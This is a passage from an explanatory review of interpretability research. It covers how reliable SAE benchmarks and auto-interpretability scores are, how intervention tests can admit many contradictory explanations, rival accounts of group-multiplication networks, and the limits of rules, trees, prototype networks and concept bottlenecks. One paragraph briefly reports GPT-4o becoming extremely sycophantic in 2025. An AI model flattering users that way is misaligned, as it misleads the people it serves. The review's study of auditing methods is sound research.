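| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
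| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two measures involve switching off latents. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the latents linked to gender. For targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents that matter most to one probe and check whether other probes still work. One SAE would have to score almost twice the average on targeted probe perturbation for a single comparison to be informative.

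Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, both measures fell as training went on, which would imply that SAEs get worse as they learn. Spurious correlation removal also fell for two of four SAEs at its usual setting of ten latents. Other measures did better but did not reliably separate similar designs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, many of the measures ranked a different variant first each time.

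For the third test, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. This test is more realistic than Korznikov and colleagues' test with 3,200 directions, because some directions are active only when others are. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared their scores with how well they recovered the directions. Sparse probing scores mostly ranked the SAEs correctly, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the relevant tasks. For targeted probe perturbation, the correlation was about zero at the usual setting. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse with 500. Even with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions.

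Chanin recommends abandoning both measures and considers sparse probing on 113 datasets the most reliable. But sparse probing can also fail to distinguish SAEs when their scores are close to the maximum. In the artificial test, nearly every SAE had over 99% accuracy on the simplest tasks when the probe could use 16 latents, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A measure can also rank trained SAEs sensibly but barely distinguish them from partly frozen ones. Apart from the noise estimates, all of Chanin's results on trained SAEs come from one language model or from artificial data.

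### The same latent, a different score

Auto-interpretability looked fairly reliable in Chanin's first test, but that result was an average over many latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) examined the scores of individual latents. It tested four scoring methods on SAEs from two language models, changing one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random sample drawn from it, the language model that described the latents, or the wording of the descriptions.

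They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within each latent)

which is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the conditions change. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. With one common scoring method, simulation, rewording the descriptions gave an ICC of 0.86 on the language model Pythia-160M, but drawing a different random sample of texts gave −0.02. A latent that scored highly with one sample was no more likely than any other to score highly with the next.

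The averages don't show this. On Pythia, the average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four very different text collections. But the ten best latents on one collection of web text and the ten best on another overlapped less than two random selections would have. An SAE's average score may therefore be fairly reliable, but a researcher who shows its ten most interpretable latents in a paper may be picking them by chance.

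Differences between SAE designs explained at most 11% of the variation in scores. On Pythia, the choice of random sample explained 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design explained less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in procedure more than differences between SAEs. This is plausible, but the designs they compared may have been about equally interpretable, in which case a perfect measure would also have found little difference. A latent that responds to computer code may also correctly receive a different score on Wikipedia, though that wouldn't explain the disagreement between two collections of general web text. The researchers suggest repeating an evaluation with several random samples before interpreting any difference in scores.

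### Are planted mechanisms anything like learned ones?

The main objection to planted answers is that nobody trains real models this way. An ordinary language model learns many tasks at once from a huge amount of text, and its mechanisms might be spread across components that also do other things. Most of the transformers built by Gupta and colleagues run a single short algorithm, and the models in *Pando* have ten labelled fields and a short rule. A method that succeeds on these could easily fail on a real model.

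Gupta et al. and Zhong et al. accept this, but reply that failure is still informative. If a method can't find a simple rule in a small model when the relevant fields have names, it is unlikely to find a subtle rule in a large model.

The reply works only if the planted setting is easier for the method being tested, and in some respects it may be harder. The networks with planted circuits had very small gradients because they were trained in an unusual way, so a gradient method that fails on them might work on an ordinary network. The SAEs in *Pando* came from a public collection that predates the fine-tuned models, so they might have no latents for the planted rules. Their failure is evidence against using ready-made SAEs to audit a newly fine-tuned model, but an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model itself might do better.

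A method's failure is easier to interpret if another method succeeds on the same models. In *Pando*, relevance patching found the planted fields much more often than GPT-5.1 did from the answers alone. The networks therefore contained the information, but the SAEs and circuit tracing didn't extract it in a form that GPT-5.1 could use. The test of the carried digit in Llama has no such positive control, so a low score there could mean either that the methods failed or that there was nothing to find.

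## Can contradictory explanations pass the same tests?

Researchers don't build a known mechanism into an ordinary network, so they can't check an explanation of it against the correct one. They can instead change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test, called an intervention, is stricter than probing, which can succeed on activations that never affect the output. But passing it supports an explanation only if rival explanations would fail, and in several cases researchers have found rivals that also pass.

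### How intervention tests work

Take the sentence about Mary and John at the store, where GPT-2 Small has to predict that John gave the apple to "Mary". To test whether one component contributes to this, a researcher can swap in its activation from another sentence:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose it is 4.
2. Run the model on a second sentence, in which Mary gives the apple, and save the component's activation.
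3. Run the model on the first sentence again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure the behaviour again. If it falls from 4 to 1, the component passes on something that differs between the two sentences, and later parts of the model use it.

A simpler test removes the component by setting its activation to zero. But the component might never output zero in normal use, so the model could fail just because it received a strange value. Swapping keeps the value realistic, but it only tests what differs between the two sentences. Both mention a store, so the swap would not reveal a component that detects stores.

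Testing components one at a time can also miss some of them. Suppose two components can each produce the right answer alone. Overwriting either one changes nothing, because the other still works, so the test misses both. The reverse test, which copies one component's activation from the first sentence into a run on the second, would find both. If the model needs both components, the reverse test misses them and the original test finds them.

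Researchers test a whole circuit by replacing everything outside it. Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit for the Mary and John task in 2022, proposed three criteria. Let *F*(*C*) be the average measure of the behaviour when only the components in *C* work normally, and let *M* be the full model.

- **Faithfulness:** *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*).
- **Completeness:** for every subset *K* of the circuit, *F*(*C* without *K*) is close to *F*(*M* without *K*).
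- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other circuit components such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes *F* substantially.

The two components that can each do the job alone show why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit with only the first component is faithful. But it isn't complete, because removing that component breaks the circuit but not the full model, which can still use the second. A circuit with both is complete and passes the minimality test, since each component matters once the other is removed.

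Checking completeness takes a lot of compute. A circuit with 20 components has over a million subsets, so researchers can only sample them. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* uses only faithfulness for its main circuit score.

Other tests, like the one for the carried digit in Llama, start from a proposed algorithm and look for its variables in the network. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

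### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always predict different data. The model *y* = *abx* is not identifiable. Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 gives the same predictions as *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, so no amount of data can show which values are correct.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of networks. Let *E* be the set of candidate explanations and *T* the tests they must pass. For a network *N*, the surviving explanations are

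*V*(*N*) = { *e* ∈ *E* : *e* passes every test in *T* on *N* }

The explanation is identifiable if *V*(*N*) has exactly one member, ignoring trivial changes such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. Two explanations conflict if they attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms, or to the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to search thoroughly so that they could count the explanations that pass the tests. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

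They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own and keeping those that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read each unit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They then started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and searched for groups of units that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and even after they discarded redundant versions, there were 159 ways to match the intermediate values to groups of units.

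### Why two inputs leave so much room

XOR takes two yes/no inputs, which have only four combinations. A subnetwork that answered at random would get all four right about one time in 16, so this is a weak test of a circuit.

The readings are loosely constrained for a similar reason. A unit's activation is a continuous number, and the interpreter decides which values count as 1. Suppose a unit has these activations:

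| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The unit computes OR with a cut-off of 0.25, copies the first input with a cut-off of 0.55, and computes AND with a cut-off of 1. Interpretations of later units have to fit with this choice, which rules out some combinations, but many remain. There are only four possible inputs, so collecting more data can't eliminate any of them.

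The search therefore shows that these tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but we can't infer much from its counts about how many explanations a language model has. The 85 circuits only had to pass a faithfulness test, so some may differ only in connections that do nothing, and a completeness test might reject others. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests.

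Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. But when the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A network that has to do more with the same units seems to allow fewer explanations, which is a reason to test explanations on harder tasks.

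Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. The problem therefore isn't limited to networks with two inputs, but the part they searched had only three, and zeros and ones are easy to tell apart.

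Having many valid explanations is not always a problem. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and predict the same results. Similarly, if two explanations of a network make the same predictions, either can be used for prediction. But they may point to different components, which is a problem for someone who wants to delete a dangerous behaviour.

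### When the mapping does the work

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers first apply an invertible function *φ*, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They then replace the coordinates assigned to one variable with those from another input, reverse *φ*, and run the rest of the network. They train *φ* to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

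In distributed alignment search, the method that did best at finding variables in the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, *φ* is linear and essentially rotates the activations. But causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if *φ* can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

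- One could list all the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the result holds because each input produces distinct activations. A flexible enough map can identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and then produce activations that lead to the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm regardless of what the network does.

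The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't give the right answers. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks experimentally, using Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm they used has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to learn the task.

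The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be. In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of items and had to determine whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply at the third layer, which suggests the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. But accuracy was almost perfect in every layer when the maps were nonlinear.

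These maps passed a test on held-out sentences, but those sentences shared names with the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, much as a probe can memorise each word's part of speech. A perfect score on new sentences is therefore weak evidence unless a map that had only memorised its training data would fail on them.

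The obvious reply is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model was trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with its performance. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly even before training. A randomised control like the one in the dead-salmon paper would therefore rule out the nonlinear map but not the linear one.

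Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. A map that is too simple will miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that some exist. Even linear maps may partly learn the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings using plain groups of units, with no transformation.

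### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

Researchers have also published rival explanations of the same kind of network without setting out to show that this could happen. A network with one hidden layer is given two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 pairs, so anyone can check all of them. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles a group and combining two of them multiplication.

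Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix *ρ*(*a*) to each shuffle *a* so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*) for the two shuffles.
2. Multiply them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by the matrix that undoes *c* and add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum, the trace, is largest when *c* = *ab*.

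Rotations show why the last step works. The matrix for a rotation by angle *θ* has a trace of 2cos *θ*, which is largest when *θ* is zero. If *c* exactly undoes the combined rotation, no rotation is left, so the trace is at its maximum.

The evidence for the algorithm looked strong. It predicted two patterns in the network's outputs, and these patterns explained 84.8% of the outputs' variance. Discarding everything else in the outputs reduced the network's loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the parts of the hidden activations that corresponded to the main matrix product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Deleting the parts that the algorithm didn't use made no difference to the loss.

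In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of 1 × 1 matrices. They concluded that it keeps track of sets of shuffles called cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

A single unit can detect that set by adding two numbers. One depends on where the first shuffle sends the card in place 5, and the other depends on which place the second shuffle moves to place 1.

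| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from first shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from second shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle sends the card from place 5 to place 2, and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match, in which case the card ends up in place 1. The unit outputs positive sums unchanged but outputs zero for negative ones, so a second unit with the signs reversed is needed to detect negative sums. If either unit's output is positive, the card from place 5 did not reach place 1. Knowing whether the card reached its end place for all 25 pairs of starting and ending places is enough to identify the combined shuffle.

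Strong evidence also supported this account. In nearly every unit, the number from each shuffle was almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. When Stander and colleagues removed the units that didn't fit, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They also argued that the earlier evidence fits the coset account just as well. For example, the outputs would show the same patterns if the network counted how many cosets two shuffles share.

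They then tested the coset account by intervention. If the network depends on whether two numbers cancel, reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should do no harm, and both results were observed. Replacing negative sums with positive ones of the same size should help, and the loss did fall.

### Interventions that a false explanation also passes

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53). Because 53 is prime, this task has no useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

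| Intervention | Shuffles | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange what the network learned for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative sums positive | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction. The coset account made correct predictions, but other accounts in which two numbers cancel would have done so too. Stander and colleagues' results therefore did little to confirm the coset account, although different results could have refuted it.

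Wu and colleagues found that each earlier account had described part of the mechanism. The main matrices in the network are 4 × 4, so they act on points in four-dimensional space. Every shuffle's matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced points in that space, just as turning an equilateral triangle by 120° rearranges its corners. The units' weights come from pairs of these points. The weights follow the matrices because the matrices move the points, and the weights are constant on cosets because many shuffles send a given point to the same place.

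The new account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Two sets of 4 × 4 matrices could work, but networks learned one much more often. The more common set needs five points and therefore 25 units, one for each ordered pair, while the other needs ten points and 100 units.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

To check that their explanation was more than plausible, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. A good explanation should let the program guarantee a high accuracy with much less computation than trying every input.

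The program works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3.

Suppose the idealised network prefers the right answer by 5 points. If the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also prefer it. If they can reduce it by as much as 6, the real network may still prefer the right answer, but the explanation doesn't prove that it does.

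The proof is faster than trying every input because it uses symmetry. If the explanation is correct, the idealised network has the same lead on every pair of shuffles, so the program needs to run it only once. For a group with |*G*| elements and a network with *m* hidden units, trying every input takes time proportional to *m*|*G*|³, while the proof takes time proportional to *m*|*G*|².

Wu and colleagues ran this on 100 networks trained on shuffles:

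| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the five-point account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from the coset account | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for nearly all the others. Many of the networks that failed lacked some of the structure in the researchers' account. For example, some had no units for certain pairs of points. Yet all 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier papers described, so checking for those patterns alone would not have revealed that anything was missing.

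Without the networks that visibly don't fit, the average guarantee for the remaining 55 is 91.7%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers looked for defects in the networks that had failed. The split is more informative, since the proofs strongly support the account for about half the networks and leave the rest unexplained.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. To write a proof, someone has to turn an informal explanation into exact calculations, and a good explanation can score low if this is done badly. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for the coset account as well as for their own, and they acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in the coset proof may have been too strict. Compact proofs don't guarantee a unique explanation either, since two accounts could both yield high guarantees with little computation. But unlike interventions,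 they measure how much checking an explanation saves.

### What toy tasks can show

Combining shuffles is a toy task, and critics of such research doubt that it reveals much about the models people worry about. A programmer can solve the task in a few lines of code, and a researcher who knows a solution can more easily guess the network's. But people use neural networks mainly for problems that nobody knows how to program. Critics expect serious failures in advanced systems to come from much less obvious mechanisms. They also point out that studying a small network can take experts months of manual work, an approach that would be impractical for a network with billions of parameters.

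Cherry-picking makes the problem worse. Researchers often present a few striking units or circuits without reporting how many they examined. With thousands of units to choose from, some false explanations will pass a test by chance, as some of the genetic markers did. There are even more possible circuits than units. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network with random weights can contain a subnetwork that performs a task well, even though its weights were never trained. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is therefore not enough to show how the full network performs it.

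The best argument for toy tasks is that researchers can check everything. Méloux and colleagues could list tens of thousands of rival explanations only because their network was tiny. On a large model, they would probably have found one good circuit and not known how many others existed. Small networks also take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them and more easily avoid cherry-picking. Wu and colleagues reported results for all 100 of their networks, including those they couldn't explain.

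Toy tasks can also expose a bad method early, as can networks with planted mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problems they found might disappear in larger models, but argue that someone would have to show this. Stander and colleagues had every possible input and well-developed mathematics to work with, and still found the work very difficult.

A correct explanation of one toy network may not fit another with the same design and training data. Chughtai and colleagues studied toy networks partly to find out whether different networks learn the same mechanism for the same task. If they do, lessons from small models are more likely to apply to large ones. The researchers found similar mechanisms across seven mathematical groups and two types of network, but the particular matrices varied with the random starting weights.

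Some discoveries do apply beyond the models in which they were made. Induction heads are components that continue a repeated pattern, predicting "B" after "A B … A". Researchers first described them in small transformers and then found them in large language models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits their discovery with leading to better designs for another type of language model.

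Even so, Potts urges interpretability researchers to study problems that matter, not just toy problems in the hope that someone else will find a use for the methods. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem.

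## Are models built to be interpretable in fact understandable?

Researchers who explain a trained network have to show that their explanation matches the network. Models that are interpretable by design are meant to avoid this step, because people read the model itself. But a part with a clear label may not do what the label suggests, and a person who can follow every part of a model may still be unable to answer questions about the whole. Critics have tested for these problems in rules and trees, networks that compare images with stored examples, networks that predict through named concepts, and language models in which almost every weight is zero.

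### Conflicting rules and wasted questions

A rule set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. If only one rule applies to a person, its conditions explain the prediction. But two rules with different predictions can both apply. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example, simplified here, in which one rule predicts "yes" if a person has a salary and a weight above 80, and another predicts "no" if the person's size is above 120 and their weight is below 85. A salaried person with a size of 130 and a weight of 82 matches both, so the prediction depends on a tie-breaking procedure that isn't part of either rule.

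Siala and colleagues looked for such conflicts in rule sets learned by two toolkits. With Orange, a data-mining package, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same input. The rules were short, with just over two conditions each, but the average set had 175. With Boomer, 99% of pairs with different predictions could apply to the same input. Boomer's rules are designed to overlap, because it adds up the votes of many rules to improve accuracy, so no single rule explains a prediction.

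These percentages probably overstate how often users would meet a conflict. A pair of rules counted if any conceivable input satisfied both. The program excluded contradictions within one feature, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, but not impossible combinations of different features, so some of the conflicts may involve people who could not exist.

Decision trees have no such conflicts, because each input follows exactly one path. But the path can include conditions that made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a bank uses a tree that first checks whether an applicant has large debts. If she does, the tree checks whether she is over 40. The bank refuses indebted applicants who are over 40, and refuses younger ones if their income is low. A 35-year-old with large debts and a low income is refused, and her path includes "40 or under", although the bank would also have refused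 her at 50. Someone who read the path as the explanation would wrongly conclude that her age had mattered.

Siala and colleagues analysed 175 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used library, and found at least one such redundant condition in every tree. On average, a third of the conditions were redundant. Trees from a commercial program that searches for optimal trees did better. Of 177 trees, 135 had redundant conditions, and about 10% of the conditions in those 135 were redundant. The optimal trees also had half as many leaves, so their smaller size may explain part of the improvement.

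Software can remove a tree's redundant conditions without changing any prediction. This is a good defense of trees, but the readable explanation then comes from the software and not directly from the tree.

### A hard question about an easy model

People may also want to know things about a tree that they can't learn from any single path. Suppose a loan form has only yes/no questions, and an applicant has answered half of them. To find out whether the bank's tree could still approve her, a program can quickly check whether any "approve" leaf is compatible with her answers so far.

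Now suppose she wants to know whether she could complete the form so that the tree approves her and would still approve her whichever single answer was changed. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proves that this question is NP-hard for decision trees. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer it for every tree in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Each possible change could send her to a different leaf, so finding one "approve" leaf isn't enough. With 30 blank answers, there are over a billion ways to complete the form.

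The same question is easy for a linear model with yes/no features. You can answer it by filling each blank with the higher-scoring answer, then checking whether any single change would push the score below the cut-off. If changing one answer does, every other way of completing the form fails too, because it scores no higher once that answer is set to the same value. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people simulated trees much more accurately than logistic regressions, so the type of model that is easier to simulate can be harder to answer other questions about.

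The proof concerns how the work grows as trees get larger, so it undermines the claim that trees are interpretable as a type, but it doesn't show that a tree with seven leaves is hard to understand. Arenas and colleagues also wrote a program that answered 60 random questions about trees with up to 1,000 leaves, taking 0.2 seconds on average and never more than 2.5. But the program handles only simpler kinds of question, for which they had proved that fast algorithms exist, so the timings are not evidence about the hard one.

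### This looks like that

Rules and trees work best on tables whose columns already mean something. For photographs, prototype networks offer a different kind of readable reason, which is that part of a new image resembles part of a training image. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies a photograph of a bird in three steps:

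1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The network compares these vectors with stored vectors called prototypes. If the closest region is at distance *d* from a prototype, the similarity is log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)), where *ε* is a tiny constant.
3. A linear layer adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the vector of a patch from a training image, so that users can see what the prototype stands for. When classifying 200 species of bird, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers.

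The final sum is easy to read, but *d* measures the distance between two vectors from a deep network, while people compare the pictures themselves. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the network's measure of similarity can differ from people's. They made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach by adding noise too faint for people to notice. They also showed that JPEG compression, which barely changes how a photograph looks, could change the similarities the model computes. A network trained on images with different levels of compression can use the compression as a cue, while its explanation shows only a wing or a beak.

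The highlighted region can also be misleading, because each vector in the grid depends on pixels well outside the region it nominally represents. The background can therefore affect what the network displays as a match between two beaks. Sacha and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this problem in 2024.

Kim, Meister and colleagues found in 2022 experiments that participants' judgements of similarity often differed from the network's. The explanations also made participants trust wrong predictions. Prototypes seemed to help the students in Hase and Bansal's study, but that evidence was weak and came from a different kind of network.

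A designer can reply that noise also fools ordinary networks, and that a prototype network at least displays the absurd match between a head and a stomach. Bontempelli and colleagues used such displays to let people reject bad prototypes and retrain the network. This helps when people can see the mismatch, but not with compression, because the two patches look as similar as they should.

### Concepts that carry extra information

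A prototype has a picture but no name, so users have to guess which aspect of the picture matters. Concept bottleneck models use named concepts, such as whether an animal has whiskers or a tail. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the image, and another predicts the class from those concepts alone. In principle, a user who sees that the network has missed the whiskers can correct that concept, and the prediction will change accordingly.

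However, the value that the network computes for "whiskers" can contain information about other things. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its bottleneck had only two concepts, each for one particular digit, such as "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The true values of these concepts would give the answer for those two digits, but the network would have to guess for the other eight, of which four are odd and four even. If all digits are equally common, accuracy should therefore be at most 20% + ½ × 80% = 60%. The network did better than its nearly uninformative concepts should have allowed.

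It could do this because it passed on probabilities instead of yes/no answers. For example, it might give an image of a 5 a 2% probability of being a 3, and an image of a 6 a 0.1% probability. Both values mean "not a 3", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the digits apart.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let *Y* be the class, *C* the true value of a concept and *Ĉ* the value that the network passes on. There is task leakage if

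*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. There is also leakage between concepts if the value for "whiskers" reveals more about "tail" than the true presence of whiskers does.

The usual scores don't reveal this problem. The network can predict every concept correctly after rounding and still send extra information in the decimals. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for these models, finds that high accuracy on the task or the concepts can hide leakage, redundant concepts and concepts with little connection to what they name.

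### Replacing the concepts with nonsense

Concepts that should be nearly useless for predicting the class can reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. It then trains one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the network's values for the same concepts. If the network's values predict the class better, they contain information about the class that the concepts don't.

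*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes all the concepts useless by shuffling their labels between training images and retraining the model. A photograph of a cat might have the concept labels of a lorry. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on a standard ten-class image set and 1% on a hundred-class one. Any accuracy above chance is leakage. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this test shows what a design can do, so a high score wouldn't reveal how much the model leaks when its labels are correct.

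The same paper therefore also tests models trained on correct labels, by replacing their predicted concepts with the true values. Three designs became more accurate, as they should if they use the concepts' meaning. A fourth, LF-CBM, became much less accurate, which suggests that it relied on something in its predicted values that the true concepts lack. But LF-CBM's concepts have continuous values, and the researchers had to use an average activation in place of each true value, so part of the drop may come from losing legitimate detail.

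A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than the true ones do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, a probabilistic version 0.108, and a design called ECBM only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on the concepts containing extra information about the class.

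Concept names can be meaningless even if the decimals in the concept scores carry no extra information. Many recent models get their concept labels from another AI model instead of from people. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in one such method, VLG-CBM, with "bird" and a random word, as in "bird pizza". The paper gives examples in which the model still predicts correctly from just one or two of these concepts. This can happen because the method looks for a concept only in images of the classes it is assigned to. If "bird pizza" is on the list for just one species, the label identifies that species, whatever the words mean. The examples show that a short, readable list of concepts can function as a list of classes, but not how often this happens.

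Designers have two main remedies for leakage. They can pass on only yes/no values, which removes the information in the decimals. This usually lowers accuracy, and it wouldn't fix "bird pizza", where the labels reveal the class. Or they can accept that the named concepts are incomplete and add a separate channel for everything else. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes several such designs. A side channel is more transparent than hidden leakage, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction, and users need to know how large that part is.

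### Language models with almost no connections

Listing in advance all the concepts that a language model needs would be very hard. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI let training determine the concepts and restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

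After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. They also let only about a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

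They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well:

1. They gave every node (a neuron or a similarly small unit) a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over ordinary code.
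2. They trained the switches to keep both the errors on the task and the number of active nodes low.
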